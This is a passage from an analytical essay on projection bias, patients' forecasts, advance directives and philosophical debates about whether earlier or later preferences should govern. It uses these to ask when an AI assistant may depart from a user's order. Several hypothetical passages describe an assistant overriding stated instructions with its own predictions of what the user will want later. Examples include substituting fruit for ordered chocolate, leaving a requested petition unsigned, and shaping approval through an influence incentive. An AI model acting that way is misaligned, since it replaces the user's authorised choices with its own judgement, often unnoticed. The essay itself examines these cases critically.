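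A larger trial also provides little evidence that rewards create a gym habit. *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits* followed 836 new members of a private gym. Some received $30 unconditionally, and the rest could earn $30, $60 or an item costing $30 by going at least nine times in their first six weeks. The rewards raised attendance only moderately in those weeks and had no effect on it afterwards. An earlier experiment by Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy had found a lasting increase of 0.64 visits a week, so payments may create habits in some groups. But researchers must establish that tastes change before they can measure how badly people predict the change.

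The gym data provide much stronger evidence of a different error, in which people overestimate how often they will go. Before the paid month, Acland and Levy's participants predicted between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many visits as they later made, and the new members in the larger trial were also substantially overconfident. Acland and Levy attribute this mainly to present bias that people fail to foresee. The overconfidence may help explain why gyms sell so many unlimited memberships, since a flat fee looks cheap to anyone who expects to go three times a week.

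Projection could still contribute, because the first predictions came at the start of a semester, when people may have been enthusiastic and assumed that their enthusiasm would last. Acland and Levy mention this possibility, but they cannot distinguish it from optimism about free time with their data.

### Attribution bias

All of these studies use the later decision to check the earlier one. We take a returned coat or an early trade-in as a sign that the purchase was a mistake, but the later judgement can also be wrong.

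Kareem Haggag and Devin Pope have described one way this happens, *attribution bias*. People judging the value of a good give too much weight to the state they were in when they consumed it before. Schilbach's lecture gives the examples of a diner who goes back to a restaurant because she was hungry on her first visit and a visitor who doesn't recommend a zoo because it rained. Both mistake an effect of hunger or rain for a quality of the restaurant or zoo.

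Attribution bias differs from projection bias because the distortion comes from a person's state when she previously consumed the good, rather than her state when she chooses. Suppose the office worker tries a new chocolate bar at half past four, when she is hungry, and it is worth 10 to her. After lunch it would be worth 2. The following week, just after lunch, she considers ordering the bar to eat after lunch the next day. She is full when she orders and will be full when she eats it, so under the α model she correctly values it at 2. With attribution bias, she remembers how good it was and attributes this partly to the bar itself. If the memory gets a quarter of the weight, she values the bar at 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4. A colleague who first tried it after lunch would value it at 2, so comparing the two would reveal the bias.

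Attribution bias complicates the evidence from returns and trade-ins. A man who buys a convertible in a warm spell and then has three weeks of rain may decide it is a bad car and trade it in early. A researcher could conclude that the warm weather made him overestimate the car, though he might otherwise have been happy with it for years. Coat returns are somewhat safer evidence because the comparison holds constant the temperature when the coat arrived.

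An assistant that learned the office worker's tastes from her ratings would make the same error. Averaging more ratings would help only if she gave them in different states. If she always eats the bar at half past four, even a hundred enthusiastic ratings would be a poor guide to what she wants after lunch.

### Cooling-off periods and return rights

In a 2000 version of their paper, Loewenstein and colleagues proposed mandatory cooling-off periods as a remedy for projection bias, so that the buyer would make her final decision in a different state. In the α model, how well this works depends on her new state and on how much trouble it is to return the purchase.

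The tent costs 120 but will be worth only 100 to its buyer. With α at 0.5, she buys it on a day when camping is worth 1.4 to her instead of the average 1. She can return it unused for a full refund, but she has to pack it up and take it back. The table shows what she does on different days if she values avoiding this trouble at 5 or 25.

| Value of camping to her that day | What she thinks the tent is worth | Return costs 5 | Return costs 25 |
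|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 120 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 1.2 | 110 | Returns it | Keeps it |
| 1.0 | 100 | Returns it | Keeps it |
| 0.8 | 90 | Returns it | Returns it |

If a return costs 5, she gets back 115 for a tent worth 100, so she should return it. She does so unless the good camping weather lasts for the whole return period. If a return costs 25, she gets back only 95 and should keep the tent, though she would have been better off not buying it. On a dull day she returns it anyway and loses another 5. A cooling-off period lets her decide again in a different state, but she can misjudge the tent's value in that state too.

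This makes the insurance cancellations hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues measured pollution relative to the day of the order, and a fall from that level can be a return to normal or a drop below it. Some buyers may have corrected a mistake they made because of the smog, while others may have cancelled a policy they needed because the air was unusually clean that week.

The cancellations also seem to reverse few of the extra sales. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 contracts on an ordinary day and 1,072 on a polluted one, and buyers normally cancel 5 in every 100. If the 4.0% is a proportional increase, cleaner air adds about two cancellations, compared with 72 extra sales. Perhaps most of the 72 extra buyers were glad to be insured, but it is also easy to let a cooling-off period expire.

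If a rule cancelled each order unless the buyer confirmed it, inertia would prevent purchases instead of preserving them. Suppose the tent's buyer has to confirm each order a week later, when the weather is unrelated to the weather on the day she ordered. If she is tempted on one day in ten, as before, her chance of ending up with the tent within thirty visits falls from 96% to about 26%. The rule would also delay every purchase, including those by people who need a tent immediately.

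Return rights also change what people buy. Kellogg Insight's *Really I can return it sold* describes a model of mail-order purchases of women's shoes. In the model, an average customer has an 8.7% chance of buying a pair in a given month if she can return them. That chance is 3 percentage points lower if she can't. Many of the extra purchases must be sensible, since customers can't tell from a catalogue whether a shoe fits. But a customer who expects to return anything she doesn't want may also buy more on impulse, and the endowment effect may lead her to keep some shoes she should have returned. A generous returns policy could then leave her with more unwanted shoes than a strict one.

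Intervening before the sale may work better for cars, because returning one is expensive. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Busse and her colleagues suggest laws encouraging sellers to help buyers into a "cool" mental state before an important transaction. Such laws would do little for a buyer whose state outlasts any reasonable delay. For example, a person who joins a gym in the first week of January and has two weeks to cancel must decide while she is still keeping her New Year's resolutions.

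## Evidence from patients and from instructions written in advance

In an *advance directive*, a person states which treatments she would accept or refuse if she became unable to decide. She usually writes it while she is fairly well, about conditions she has never experienced. How well it serves her depends partly on how accurately she can judge what life in those conditions would be worth to her. If she misjudges this, she may be too ill to object when other people carry out her instructions.

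### The quality-of-life gap

Dialysis can keep people with kidney failure alive by filtering their blood through a machine, usually three times a week for about three hours. In *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public*, Sackett and Torrance (1978) had a random sample of the public rate descriptions of various health conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), nonpatients in the study expected a quality of life of 0.39 on dialysis, while dialysis patients reported 0.56.

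The choice between these two ratings affects health spending. Economists often compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they produce, which Brazier (2005), in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, describes as important in judging cost-effectiveness. To calculate QALYs, they multiply each year of life by a rating like these, so ten years on dialysis count as 3.9 QALYs by the public's rating and 5.6 by the patients'. The patients' rating makes keeping people on dialysis alive look more worthwhile. It also makes preventing kidney failure look less worthwhile, because replacing ten years on dialysis with ten healthy years adds only 4.4 QALYs instead of 6.1.

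The gap also varies with the health problem, according to *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life* (2014), a news release from the health economics society ISPOR. An adviser therefore can't correct healthy people's forecasts by adding 0.17 to each one.

The simplest explanation is that healthy people underestimate how well patients adapt. A rival explanation is that patients and healthy people use the scale differently. *It must be awful for them* points out that people who rate a health condition also have to decide what the numbers mean. A seventy-year-old man on dialysis might rate his life 0.7 because he is doing well compared with the other patients on his ward. A healthy person who imagined his life accurately might still rate it 0.5 because she compares it with her own.

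People do shift their standards in this way. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites research showing that people rate their health relative to others about their age, and answer differently when they know a survey is addressing them as patients. The paper concludes, however, that these shifts cannot be the main reason for the gap. If vague scales caused the gap, more precise ones should narrow it, but Loewenstein and colleagues report that they widened it.

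### Patients followed over time

Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel (2001) followed the same patients over time instead of comparing different people. They asked patients waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life in a year, with and without a transplant, and then asked them a year later how good their lives were. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, those who had received a kidney reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who had not reported a higher one. Researchers found a similar pattern in a study of people taking HIV tests.

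This design rules out the explanation that patients are simply more cheerful than non-patients. It does not fully rule out the rival account, because a person's standards can change within a year. Someone with a new kidney may start comparing herself with healthy colleagues and give a lower rating, while someone still on dialysis may come to expect less and give a higher one. These changes would produce the results Jepson's team found even if everyone had forecast their daily lives correctly.

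Smith, Jepson and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting and misremembering*, also found that transplant patients overestimated how much their lives would improve. Their lives did improve, so a patient who wanted a transplant for that reason was still right to want one. The patients also misremembered how good their lives had been before the operation. This makes retrospective evaluation a weaker standard, because if a patient remembers dialysis as worse than she found it at the time, she will give the transplant too much credit.

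### Moods on dialysis

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, asked people about their mood as they went about their lives, to avoid relying on memory and overall judgements. They matched 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at a random moment in each 90-minute or two-hour period of the day. At each beep, they rated the mood they had been in just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They also estimated their average mood in other circumstances.

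| | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| The same week, as they remembered it | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Estimated mood on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimated mood if they had never had kidney disease | 1.16 | |

The healthy people expected to feel bad more than good on dialysis, but the patients' average mood was clearly positive. The difference of 0.13 between the two groups' recorded moods could easily be due to chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a real difference of up to about 0.3. Even that would be far smaller than the drop of about one point from their typical week that the healthy people predicted.

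Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and unhappy patients might have been more likely to refuse. To check, Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to patients who had declined, whose average mood was 0.74. The researchers could not rule out that "very pleasant" means something different to patients than to healthy people, but they doubted it, partly because the quality-of-life gap had persisted in other work using scales that do not allow such differences in meaning.

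The patients were no better at imagining health than the healthy people were at imagining dialysis. They thought they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 that healthy people recorded. They had adapted more than they realised, so asking a patient how much happiness she has lost to her illness may also produce an overestimate.

More recent studies with similar methods show that an average can hide a lot of variation in how patients feel. *Diurnal and Daily Symptom Variation in Patients with End Stage Kidney Disease* found that patients had more severe symptoms on dialysis days. *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue* followed 156 patients for a week, and many reported that both their fatigue and their mood worsened after a session. These studies compared patients' good and bad days, not patients with healthy people, so they don't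 contradict the earlier result. A healthy person may correctly predict that she would be exhausted after a session but still misjudge how she would feel over the whole week.

Patients also care about more than their mood. Riis and colleagues note that people value meaning, achievement and identity, and may fear illness because of its effect on those. Someone on dialysis can be in a good mood most of the time and still badly want a transplant so that she can travel for work.

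None of these results provides an estimate of α. Under the α model, a healthy person's forecast lies between how she would feel about dialysis before adapting and how she would feel afterwards. Riis and colleagues measured only how patients felt afterwards, since all of them had been on dialysis for at least three months.

### Thinking about adaptation

*Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein, 2005) compared two ways of trying to improve healthy people's forecasts, by drawing their attention either to adaptation or to other parts of a patient's life. Before judging what life with a disability would be like, people in the adaptation exercise recalled an upsetting experience and considered how their feelings about it had changed.

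In the test that Loewenstein and colleagues cite against focalism, thinking about adaptation sometimes helped, but the broader prompts, which came in many versions, made forecasts more extreme. The diary, by contrast, made the football fans' forecasts more moderate. One plausible reason is that a football result doesn't affect the rest of the week, while a disability affects much of it. Someone who lists her commute, job and holidays before imagining paraplegia may find more things that it would spoil.

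The adaptation exercise also suggests the expected answer, so people may have raised their estimates because they guessed what the researchers wanted. The same advice could mislead people who have just become disabled. Peeters, Smith, Loewenstein, Ubel and colleagues found in two studies that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve significantly but later reported little improvement.

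This result does not fit the α model, because no α between 0 and 1 describes people who expect more change than occurs. The same was true of the resident who wrongly expected to get used to traffic noise. Healthy people and newly disabled people seem to err in opposite directions, so an adviser would need to know which group a person belongs to before telling her that people adapt.

### Preferences during labour

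Adaptation to kidney failure takes months or years, but a 1984 study of childbirth by Jay Christensen-Szalanski found preferences that changed within hours. He asked a small group of women how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia, about a month before the birth, at several stages of labour and about a month after. Beforehand and in early labour, the women tended to want to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, their preferences shifted sharply towards avoiding pain, and a month after the birth they had shifted back.

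The hot-cold empathy gap could explain the change if the women, while comfortable, had underestimated how much the pain would matter to them. Present bias could also explain it, because anaesthesia relieves pain at once while any drawbacks mostly come later. Christensen-Szalanski interpreted the results in terms of how people discount later consequences. A woman having her first child could also have changed her mind because she had learned what labour pain feels like.

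The women's return to their original preference does not prove that they had been right all along. What they wanted before labour matched their judgement afterwards, and only their preference during active labour differed. But they gave both matching answers when they were not in pain. People who are not in pain may underestimate it both when they look ahead and when they look back, in which case the two answers share the same error and are not independent evidence.

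### How stable treatment preferences are

Researchers who study advance directives mostly ask seriously ill people the same questions several times and count how many change their answers. Earlier reviews found that preferences were fairly stable. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients and concluded the opposite. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

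Much of this disagreement comes from how often researchers questioned patients. The earlier reviews relied on studies that did so only twice, a short time apart. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer at least once. Among the 15 studies they rated as good, the share of unstable patients was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. They describe this analysis as exploratory because it included so few studies.

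The share of patients who seem unstable inevitably rises as researchers repeat a question. If each patient has a 15% chance of changing her answer at each repetition, 15% will seem unstable after being asked twice. After being asked seven times, the most in any of the 25 studies, 62% will, although the patients are no more changeable. The count also includes people who change their minds and then change back, like the women in labour. A directive that records such a patient's first answer may match what she wants when doctors use it.

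On the other hand, the count could be too low, because a few studies treated patients who dropped out as having stable preferences. Researchers can also miss changes if they question patients infrequently. In one study, patients stated their goals twice over six years, and fewer than a quarter changed them. In another, dying patients reported their will to live every 12 hours, and it rose and fell with their health and emotions.

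Preferences changed in different directions. Murali and colleagues describe individual studies in which patients who had recently been in hospital became more likely to want to die at home, and patients who felt hopeless moved towards preferring quality of life over length of life. In another study, heart failure patients who misunderstood their prognosis tended to move towards aggressive treatment. Adjusting every old directive in the same direction, whether towards more or less aggressive treatment, would therefore be wrong for some of these patients.

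Age and gender did not predict whose preferences would change in any of the nine studies that tested them. One study found that patients with no clear initial preference about where to die were the most likely to change, while those who wanted to die at home were the least likely. Depression, distress and poor understanding of the illness were each linked to change in at least one study. Discussing future care did not reliably make preferences more stable. In one study, patients who already had a plan were more likely to change where they wanted to die.

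These findings do not show how much of the instability comes from poor forecasting. Murali and colleagues cite projection bias as part of the explanation, which fits preferences that change with a patient's mood. But a patient who changes her mind when she learns that her cancer is incurable may be responding sensibly to a new fact.

Some wishes seem to be more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and measured how important various aims were to them. Only 61% gave a consistent answer about extending their lives, compared with 86% about being comfortable. The share who rated extending life as important fell from 43% at the start to 32% after 12 weeks, then rose to 39% after 24, although some of this change may be due to people leaving the study. Most people rated comfort as important throughout, which left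 less room for change. Even so, the wish to extend life was the least stable, and it matters most to an instruction about resuscitation or a ventilator.

People's preferences about a hypothetical illness can also differ from their choices when they are ill. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a review of studies of people with several long-term conditions, found that most were willing to have specific life-sustaining treatments in their current state of health, but fewer wanted them when they imagined being terminally ill or dependent on others. This may be because patients failed to foresee how they would adapt, but the imagined conditions were also worse than their real ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same patients again after they had become dependent.

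Some clinicians have concluded that planning should prepare patients, and the people who will speak for them, to make the best possible decisions when the time comes, rather than produce a list of treatments. Sudore and Fried argue for this, and Murali and colleagues recommend much the same. This removes the need to forecast as long as the patient can still take part. If she can't, her representative has to guess what she would want, and may know her wishes less well than she did when she wrote her directive.

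### Conflicts between an instruction and a present wish

The law usually handles such conflicts according to whether the patient has *capacity*, meaning that she can understand the decision, weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, an advance decision to refuse treatment takes effect only once she has lost capacity. Until then, her present wish prevails. A woman in labour who still has capacity can therefore accept an epidural she refused in her birth plan, even if she regrets it a month later.

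Under the Act, a refusal binds doctors after the patient loses capacity if it is valid and applicable. It is not valid if she has since done something clearly inconsistent with it, and it does not apply if circumstances have arisen that she did not anticipate and that would have affected her decision. In *Re PW* (2021), the Court of Protection considered a refusal of blood transfusions signed twenty years earlier by a Jehovah's Witness who now had dementia. The judge decided that the refusal was no longer valid because of things the patient had done since.

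A Dutch woman with dementia had asked in writing for euthanasia, but when staff at her nursing home raised the subject, she said more than once that she did not want to die yet. Her doctor sedated her and carried out the written request. In 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled that doctors may follow such a request from a patient with advanced dementia who can no longer express her will, if they meet the law's other conditions. Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser famously disagreed about whether an earlier self should have this authority.

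People with recurring mental illness sometimes write instructions to overrule what they will say later. In a *self-binding directive*, or Ulysses contract, someone with bipolar disorder might ask doctors to admit her to hospital during her next manic episode even if she objects. She expects her later wishes to conflict with her current ones, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food.

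Legal systems give these directives different amounts of force. In the US state of Washington, a person who writes a mental health directive can choose whether she can revoke it while she lacks capacity. The Dutch law on compulsory mental health care, in force since 2020, provides for self-binding declarations, but a judge must still authorise the treatment. In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 2025 provides for "advance choice documents", in which people record their wishes about future treatment. Clinicians must consider these wishes but don't have to follow them.

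Many of the people such directives would bind seem to want them. Tania Gergel and her colleagues reported in 2021 that 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder in a British survey supported self-binding directives. Most supporters said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. They could often draw on memories of earlier episodes, which someone writing a directive before developing dementia cannot do. But they answered while fairly well, and the survey could not show how people feel after doctors have enforced a directive against their objections.

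## Arguments over which preference has authority

A doctor may know exactly what a patient wrote in her directive and what she wants now, and still not know which to follow. Better measurements wouldn't help, because the experiments show that people's earlier and later preferences differ, and sometimes by how much, but not which the doctor should follow. For that, the doctor needs an argument for why one preference should have authority over the other.

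### The case for the query-time intention

When the office worker orders a chocolate bar, she gives her assistant permission to spend her money on that, not on an apple. If it buys an apple and she enjoys it on Tuesday, her enjoyment can't easily count as permission, because the assistant has already acted. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, notes that it is doubtful whether anyone can consent to something after the event.

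She can also compare the delivery with the order to check whether the assistant followed her instruction. She can't check a prediction about her wishes this way, because if an apple arrives, nobody finds out how she would have felt about the bar.

An assistant that acts on a user's predicted wishes could replace her judgement with its own without anyone noticing. If its developers trained it to favour healthy food, it might predict every time that she will want fruit, and each time it substituted fruit for what she chose, it would seem to be serving her.

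These arguments are about who should decide, and they leave open what would be best for her. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that we should give no extra weight to a person's present desires when working out what is in her interests. But we may still think it wrong to override those desires for her own good, because doing so infringes her autonomy. Someone could therefore accept all the evidence about bad forecasts and still hold that the assistant should send the bar.

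The case is weaker when the assistant's question has shaped the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Suppose the office worker would answer "a chocolate bar" to "Something sweet for Tuesday?" and "an apple" to "What would you like after lunch?" She would have authorised either order, so her authority alone doesn't determine which question the assistant should have asked.

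### The case for the outcome-time preference

The office worker has to live with her choice of snack on Tuesday, when the hunger that made chocolate attractive has gone. By then she also knows that she is full and doesn't have to predict it. Knowing instead of predicting is a small advantage for a snack but a large one for an illness such as kidney failure, which healthy people expected to be much worse than patients found it.

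Also, the person she is on Tuesday had no say in the order she placed a week earlier. That decision resembles a guardian's, and we expect guardians to consider the wishes of the person who will live with the result.

Living with a result doesn't always make someone the best judge of it. A person in a manic episode knows what mania is like, but she may still have been right to ask doctors in advance to overrule her. The result also usually outlasts the moment of choice. An office worker eats a snack in five minutes but may feel its effects all afternoon, and her preference may change several times, so somebody has to decide which of those later preferences counts.

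### Parfit's poet

Parfit examined a theory that the best life for a person is the one that best fulfils her desires over her whole life. If it makes no difference when she has a desire, her past desires should count along with her present and future ones.

Some past desires lose their authority once the person no longer has them, because they were conditional on lasting. Parfit's example is wanting to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to by then. He thinks many desires that people expect to enjoy fulfilling are conditional in this way. The office worker's order probably reflected one of them. If asked whether she wanted the chocolate even if she no longer felt like it on Tuesday, she would probably have said no. In that case, she intended to have the chocolate only if she still wanted it, so following her preference on Tuesday is consistent with what she intended when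 she ordered.

Other desires are unconditional. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted most to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. He then lost the desire, although he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile. If past desires count as much as present ones, he has a strong reason to write poems now, even though he no longer wants to. He writes that most people would find this hard to believe.

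Rejecting that conclusion raises a problem about future desires. If Parfit can ignore a desire because it is past, it is less clear why he must give full weight to one he doesn't have yet. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, accepts part of this challenge and agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority in a present decision. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* also treats it as unclear what to say when a person gets what she wanted after she has stopped wanting it.

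Carroll and colleagues adapt the poet example to an AI assistant. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write poems after he no longer wanted to.

Parfit treats values differently from other desires. In an example he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man loves risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If he had to weigh both sets of values equally, he might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks this would be irrational, because the young man would be giving equal weight to what he now believes is worthless. A person has to act on the values she accepts at the time. If she expects to become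 wiser and can already see what she will conclude, she has in effect changed her mind.

This argument is of limited use to an assistant. It implies that the young man and the middle-aged man should each act on the values he holds at the time. An assistant with instructions from both may not share either man's values, so it can't settle the conflict by consulting its own beliefs about what matters.

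### Earlier wishes of people with dementia

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, argued in 1993 that a person's earlier wishes can outrank her present ones. He discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and painted much the same picture again and again. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease.

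Dworkin distinguished *experiential interests*, or interests in having enjoyable experiences, from *critical interests*, or interests in living the kind of life one believes to be good. Treatment would serve Margo's experiential interests. But she could no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so nothing had replaced her earlier view. Dworkin concluded that respect for her autonomy required doctors to follow her earlier refusal of treatment, even though she was enjoying her life.

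Rebecca Dresser, who works on law and medical ethics, replied in 1995 that many people don't try to give their lives an overall shape and take things as they come. People who sign such documents also tend to know little about dementia, and they can't revise their decision once they have experienced it. Dresser would give priority to the current patient, who would lose a life she enjoys. Agnieszka Jaworska added in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not merely want them, long after they have lost the ability to plan.

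The dispute is about what a person must be able to do to revoke her earlier decision. Dworkin thinks she must be able to judge her life as a whole, Jaworska thinks she must only still value something, and Dresser thinks Margo's present interests are enough. None of these views supports sending the office worker a bar after she has asked for an apple. She has lost no capacity since placing the order, so all three would let her change her mind.

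### Preferences adapted to bad circumstances

In 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster gave a reason to distrust later preferences. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called this *adaptive preference formation*, in which a person comes to want something less because she can't have it, without noticing why. If we judge only by whether the fox is satisfied, keeping the grapes out of reach does him no harm, and we could justify almost any deprivation by waiting for people to get used to it.

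Elster thought only some of the preferences that follow a change of circumstances are suspect. A person may decide to stop wanting what she can't have, or may learn from experience that she prefers her new life. He suggested looking at whether the preference would reverse. If someone who moved from the city to a village and came to prefer it would prefer the city again soon after moving back, she has probably just adapted to wherever she lives, but if she would still prefer the village, she has probably learned from trying both.

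An assistant could create the same problem by narrowing the options. If it stopped offering chocolate, the office worker might say within a month that she no longer cared for it. Offering the chocolate again would be a better test than asking whether she was satisfied with the fruit.

Elster's objection concerns people who have stopped wanting the alternative, so it doesn't apply directly to the dialysis patients, who reported good moods but may still have wanted a transplant.

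### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often choose by imagining what they will later be glad to have done. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, considers whether she should work on a paper or go to the cinema. She expects to be glad tomorrow if she works, so she works. This seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old could use the same reasoning to justify having a baby. She would love the child and be glad it existed, yet Harman thinks she clearly should wait.

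One problem is that the girl will be glad whether she has a child now or waits and has a different child in her twenties. Harman thinks this is only part of the explanation, because it might suggest that both choices are reasonable. The girl also can't simply pick the choice that will make her more glad. Harman describes a woman with four children who knows that a fifth would leave the whole family worse off. She would be intensely glad if she had the child, because she would love it, but only mildly glad to have been prudent if she didn't.

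Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, and won't be worse informed or a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because the truth doesn't change and a better-informed future self is a kind of expert about it. But what it is reasonable to want can change without anyone learning anything. Because she loves her child, a mother can reasonably prefer that he exists, even if her life would have gone better had she waited. At fourteen, before she has the child, she doesn't yet have that reason.

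In ordinary cases, expecting to be glad of a choice is still useful evidence that it is the better one. Harman, for example, will be glad to have worked on the paper because working was the better choice. The expected gladness is not good evidence when it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

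Howard applies the question to decisions made for other people. She retells the story of an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The father might have predicted this gratitude, but that would not have justified breaking his son's legs. Howard argues that a decision-maker has to consider the person's likely attitudes in every relevant future. If the son had grown up with sound legs, he would probably not have wished that his father had broken them.

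The philosopher John Rawls gave the related case of a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient adopt new beliefs and approve of the treatment. An assistant with an influence incentive is in a similar position. But Howard points out that piano lessons also help cause a child's later approval of them. She thinks it matters whether the person can give reasons for their approval that don't depend merely on the treatment having worked.

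Ratings collected after delivery are open to both Howard's objection and Rawls's.

### Experiences that people cannot value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that for some choices a person can't make the forecast at all. She calls an experience *transformative* if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and it also changes what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. On the standard account of rational choice, a person assigns each outcome a value and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. People who have never had a child don't know what having one will be like for them, so on Paul's view they can't assign that value. Even if they could, it would be unclear whether to use their current values or those they would have as parents.

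Paul suggests that she should instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become.

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) denies that pregnancy and parenthood are impossible to imagine in advance. She adds that even if they were, a woman could decide rationally by relying on other people's testimony. But as Harman also discusses, parents may say that having children was the right choice because they are glad their own children exist, and they could reasonably be glad of that even if the choice was not right.

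Pettigrew has proposed treating the unknown value as one more uncertainty. If a woman thinks parenthood is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2 to her, she can use the average of 5. Testimony would help her set the odds. Paul worries that a person who chooses by other people's averages gives up making the choice from her own point of view. That loss seems serious when she is deciding whether to become a parent but small when she is ordering lunch.

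Data about other parents may show what the woman will value later, but they leave open the second half of Paul's problem, which is how much those later values should count today.

### Weighing the selves

In a 2019 book, Pettigrew proposed that a person should choose by taking a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. He argued that past selves have some claim because they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. A person may also give more weight to selves more closely connected to her present one.

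Suppose the office worker can move to her firm's Lisbon office or stay where she is. As a student she longed to live abroad. She no longer wants to, but colleagues who moved tell her they came to love it. The table gives the value of each option to her at different times, on a scale from 0 to 10. The last row shows how she would rate the life she had chosen.

| Self | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|
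| As a student | 10 | 2 |
| Now | 4 | 7 |
| Five years from now | 9 | 6 |

If only her present values count, she should stay, by 7 to 4. If all three sets of values count equally, she should move, by about 7.7 to 5. If the student's values don't count and the other two sets count equally, the options tie at 6.5.

Small changes in the weights can also reverse the result. With weights of 0, 0.55 and 0.45, staying scores 6.55 and moving scores 6.25. If she shifts 0.1 of the weight from her future self to the student, moving scores 6.35 and staying scores 6.15. The extra weight on an ambition she gave up years ago then changes where she lives, although nobody has learned anything new about Lisbon or about her.

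The scales cause a similar difficulty. Suppose she has become more restrained in her ratings, so that her present preference for staying is worth 6 points on the student's scale rather than 3. With the student's weight at zero, moving then wins only if her present self gets less than a third of the weight, rather than less than half. An assistant can't observe the right weights or the right conversion between scales in her behaviour. Whoever sets them largely decides the case, even if the calculation looks neutral.

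### Correcting the forecast inside an instruction

Sometimes an assistant doesn't have to choose between the two preferences, because the instruction refers to the later one. Suppose the office worker says, "Order whatever I'll enjoy most on Tuesday. A chocolate bar, I suppose." She has stated an aim and a guess about how to achieve it. If the assistant has good evidence that she will enjoy an apple more, ordering one corrects her guess and serves her aim. Similarly, a travel agent might book a different train for a client who wants to be in Leeds by noon but names one that doesn't stop there.

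Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, distinguishes between wanting something *de dicto*, meaning under a description, and *de re*, meaning wanting the particular thing that fits the description. Christiano applied this distinction to the AI system, which should try to do "what its operator wants" under that description, even if it is wrong about what that is. The distinction also applies to the operator's own instructions. The office worker wants whatever she will enjoy, and wants the bar only because she believes she will enjoy it.

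Her forecasting error is then a mistake about a fact, and correcting it doesn't put the assistant's judgement about how she should live above hers. The earlier argument from authorisation doesn't rule out correcting it either, because she authorised the assistant to send what she would enjoy.

The assistant still has to forecast better than she does, which is hard. In the snack experiment, an assistant would have been wrong every time if it had substituted fruit for the unhealthy snacks that hungry people ordered for after lunch.

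### Where the correction stops

A plain order gives the assistant much less room to interpret it. If the office worker asks for a particular bar at half past one on Tuesday, she may expect to enjoy it, or she may have promised it to a colleague. Almost every order has a purpose, so an assistant that acted on its guesses about the purpose could reinterpret any instruction and still claim to be obeying it. One safeguard is to correct only forecasts she has stated or would readily recognise as her own if asked.

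The argument also fails when a person's values change. Suppose she asks the assistant to sign a petition for her, and data about similar people suggest that she will disagree with it at fifty. Her instruction contains no forecast of her later views, so there is no forecasting error to correct. If the assistant leaves the petition unsigned, it has sided with her future values against her present ones. Like Nagel's young man, she can know about the likely change and still have good reason to sign.

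It is even harder to decide which preference should prevail when someone has asked to be held to an earlier decision, because serving the later preference would defeat the request. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant may correctly predict that she will want fast food on Friday, but Alice gave the instruction because she predicted this too.

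Her request may still depend on a different forecast. Perhaps she expected the refusals to be mildly annoying, and they make her miserable. If she asked for help only on the assumption that it would be bearable, releasing her might serve her original intention. But a person who wants fast food has a motive to call the refusals unbearable, so the assistant would need evidence beyond her complaint on Friday night.

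### Inform, agree or follow the person's own rule

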